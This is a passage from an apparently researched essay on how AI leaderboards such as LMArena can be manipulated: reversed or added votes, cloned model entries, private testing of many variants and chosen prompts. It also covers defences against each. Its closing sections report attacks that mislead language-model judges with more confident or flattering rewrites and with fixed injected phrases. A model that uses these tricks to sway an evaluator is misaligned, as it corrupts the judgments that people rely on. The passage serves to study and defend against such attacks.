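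The number of votes a contestant must manipulate to get a given boost grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. When the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, manipulating the same share of votes gave about the same boost. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so manipulating 10% of them would take more than 500,000 votes. Applying the result to LMArena assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the sizes tested, and the researchers created the larger datasets by resampling the original votes.

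The simulation also makes some attacks look easier than they would be on a live leaderboard, which the researchers did not try to manipulate. Their main results for strategic voting assume that voters can tell which models they are comparing. Each added copy came with all the votes that the original had received, so ten copies of an average model, with about 3,600 comparisons, would add about 36,000 votes. On a real arena, new entries would have to wait for visitors to compare them.

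### How few votes can decide first place

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the smallest changes that would give a leaderboard a new leader. In a set of 57,477 arena votes, they could do this by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Other datasets were more stable. On MT-Bench, which has only 3,355 human judgments, they had to reverse 46 votes, and adding votes equal to 5% of the dataset didn't change the leader.

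These are worst cases, because the search had access to every vote and could select the most influential ones. They also reflect how close the leading models were. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be statistically clear, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, they needed 13 times as many changes on average.

A leaderboard can make small manipulations less rewarding by reporting its uncertainty. Beside each model's rank, Arena now shows a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow. But it still gives every model a unique rank, so a developer who gains two places through a few hundred votes can advertise the higher rank.

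### Clones as lottery tickets

T and U help R because the judges disagree about Q and R, and adding more judges with the same mix of opinions would not remove the advantage. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that clones can also help when all voters share the same preferences and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

A developer can improve its chance of coming first by entering several copies of the same model. Each copy receives its own votes, so its estimated score has its own random error, and the developer benefits from whichever copy happens to score highest. If four developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 25% chance of coming first. If one of them enters three copies, that developer's chance rises to 3/6, or 50%. This advantage would disappear with unlimited votes, because identical models would then get identical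 scores.

Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true strengths of its models, then simulated new votes with one to five clones of each model. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. Small errors can change many ranks because the models are so close in strength. The top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time.

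### Private testing

A developer can get the same benefit without listing several models publicly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMArena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and then publish only the version they preferred. The paper found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

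Two identical copies of one model were entered to test how much luck could affect a score. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the best of several scores. Intervals of about ±20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is more than the gap that contained four models.

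The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The objection is fair because when variants really differ, part of the gain comes from choosing a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

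The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has models on it.

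Private entries also give contestants data. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model with different amounts of arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from arena prompts, was 23.5% with none and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the training data. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

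A developer can enter a different model from the one it releases to the public, as Meta did with Llama 4 on LMArena. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version separately. The organisers had also defended private testing by saying that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored best.

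Fresh votes are the obvious remedy, because a variant's luck in testing doesn't carry over to new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still allows developers to test several variants privately, but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. If the test votes still count, they leave part of the error in place. For example, pooling 3,000 test votes with 2,000 fresh ones would reduce an 11-point overstatement only to 6.6 points, while using only the fresh votes would remove it.

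The policy also requires a developer that offers a model on the site before its official release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ.

### Defending against added models

The simplest defence is to restrict who can enter what. An undated version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which should keep people from entering copies of someone else's model. It doesn't stop a developer from entering several similar models of its own. These are hard to detect because the operator often can't inspect a company's models, and the developer can disguise a copy with small changes.

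A leaderboard could also combine votes with the harmonic version of the Borda count, which gives an item 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Pushing a rival from tenth place to 12th then lowers its score very little. According to studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting and nomination seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version, than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections.

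In the running example, the harmonic count gives Q 2.00 points, R 1.83, P 1.58 and S 0.83. Two copies of R still make R win, because they push Q from second to fourth place in C's ranking and lower its total to 1.75. But making P win takes 11 copies instead of four. The harmonic count therefore makes some manipulations much harder, but a close contest near the top is just as easy to manipulate.

Fleisig and colleagues adapt this idea to the Bradley-Terry model. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results, then multiply the wins of the model at rank *r* by

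*1 − β + β/r*

When *β* is 0, every win counts fully, as in the standard model. When *β* is 0.75, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts as 0.325 of a win by the first. They tested several values against added models:

| *β* | Largest boost for any model | Average of each model's largest boost | Rank correlation with the standard order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
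| 0.5 | 10 | **2.63** | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | **8** | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers recommend a value of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest boost but slightly raises the average one. A value of 0.5 seems at least as good because it lowers both and changes the original order less. All the figures come from one dataset, so the best value may differ on others. The researchers have not yet measured how the weighting affects the other attacks.

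Hays and colleagues propose a defence against lucky clones that doesn't require anyone to detect them. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two clones and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1,195 and the second 1,210, the leaderboard lowers the second to 1,195. If the scores are the other way round, neither changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the first clone's, so the second clone doesn't give it another chance at a high score.

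When developers rank their own models correctly, this correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. But a developer may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to misreport. If it ranks a strong closed model above an open one, an unluckily low score for the closed model would also lower the open model's score on a leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately on each leaderboard, or only when the models' confidence intervals overlap.

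This defence would not help Q against T and U. The copies already score below R, so it would have nothing to lower, and R would still win. A leaderboard whose voters want different things also needs protection against that effect.

### Defending against chosen prompts and false votes

Grouping the prompts and fixing each group's weight limits how much adding many similar prompts can change a model's overall win rate. Suppose a model wins 80% of its 100 comparisons in one language and 50% of its other 3,900, for an overall win rate of 50.75%. Adding 1,000 comparisons in its best language, at the same 80% win rate, raises the overall rate to 56.6%. If that language keeps its original 2.5% share of the total weight, the overall rate stays at 50.75%.

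Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving all groups equal weight. This blocks the flood too, but a language with 20 votes would then count as much as English, and a few false votes in it could have a large effect. The operator must also choose the groups without knowing which subject a manipulator will pick. The researchers outline, but have not tested, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that avoids fixed groups by measuring how similar the prompts and answers are, so that repeated comparisons of the same kind add less and less.

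Requiring voters to log in and verify their identity makes it harder for one person to cast thousands of votes. An operator can also look for voters whose choices nearly always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes hurt it, and can stop people from viewing many comparisons while voting on only a few. These checks are weaker against a large group of people who each mix false votes with honest ones. They also do little against prompts chosen to favor a model, because those votes can all be sincere.

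### Answers written to please the judge

Contestants can change the style of their answers no matter how entries and voters are restricted. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether language models are easier to mislead when they compare two answers or when they score each one separately. They used four Llama and Qwen models as judges, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

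In one experiment, after a judge preferred one of two MT-Bench answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. Judges that compared the answers directly switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When judges scored each answer from 1 to 7, the preference switched in only about 9%. The results were similar for all three styles, and large judges did no better than small ones.

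A switch may be correct, because a clearer or more confident answer to an open-ended question may be better. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts that each contained three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. A program could check whether an answer followed these instructions, and the researchers told the judges to consider nothing else. When two answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85–93% of cases but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

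Frequent ties alone would not show that scoring is better, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never be distracted by style but would be useless. Answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions provide more convincing evidence. Making these answers sound more assertive clearly reduced the judges' accuracy in direct comparisons, especially when an answer broke only one or two instructions, but it hardly changed accuracy based on separate scores. The scores therefore reflected real differences between answers, in addition to being less sensitive to style.

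### Whether the fault lies in asking or combining

Tripathi and colleagues also isolated the effect of how judges give their verdicts from the effect of how a leaderboard combines them. They collected direct comparisons and separate scores, converted the scores into wins and losses, and ranked the models from each set using Elo, a rating system closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. When they made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, those models climbed sharply in the ranking based on direct comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores. Both rankings used Elo, so the difference came from how the researchers had asked for the judgments.

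Vulnerability to stylistic tricks comes mostly from asking evaluators to compare answers directly. Converting existing scores into ranks does not create the same vulnerability, but it can magnify a small bias. If a confident tone raises one of two equally good answers from 5.00 to 5.05, its average score barely changes, but its rank changes from a tie to a full win. Rounding scores to whole numbers would restore the tie, but it would also hide equally small differences in quality. Added copies, by contrast, exploit the rule for combining judgments, even if every judgment is accurate.

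Earlier evidence partly supports this. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that direct comparisons amplify language models' preference for long or authoritative answers. But *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that direct comparisons resisted a different attack better than separate scores did. In that attack, a contestant adds a fixed phrase to any answer to mislead the judge.

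This may be because each comparison ran in both orders, so the phrase had to work in either position, whereas a phrase aimed at separate scores only has to push the judge towards the top mark. A follow-up test suggested that something else about comparisons also contributed. Running both orders doesn't protect against style, since Tripathi and colleagues did so and style still affected their comparisons.

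Direct comparisons can also be more accurate when nobody is trying to mislead the judge, as they were in Landesberg's best-of-two test. When GPT-5's scores tied in that test, its comparisons were right 94.1% of the time if the reference labels were far apart and 66.3% if they were close. Style is most likely to decide the result in close pairs, which are common when a developer compares several answers from one good model. None of these studies tested stylistic tricks on judges as capable as the best current models, so the 35% and 9% figures may not apply to those models.

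A judge can also assess each answer separately before comparing them. Jeong and colleagues built a method that does this within a single comparison. It improved accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes answers designed to look better than they are, and beat separate scoring on MT-Bench. A developer who needs the finer distinctions of direct comparison can try this method first. They can then rewrite some losing answers in a more confident tone and count how often the verdict changes.
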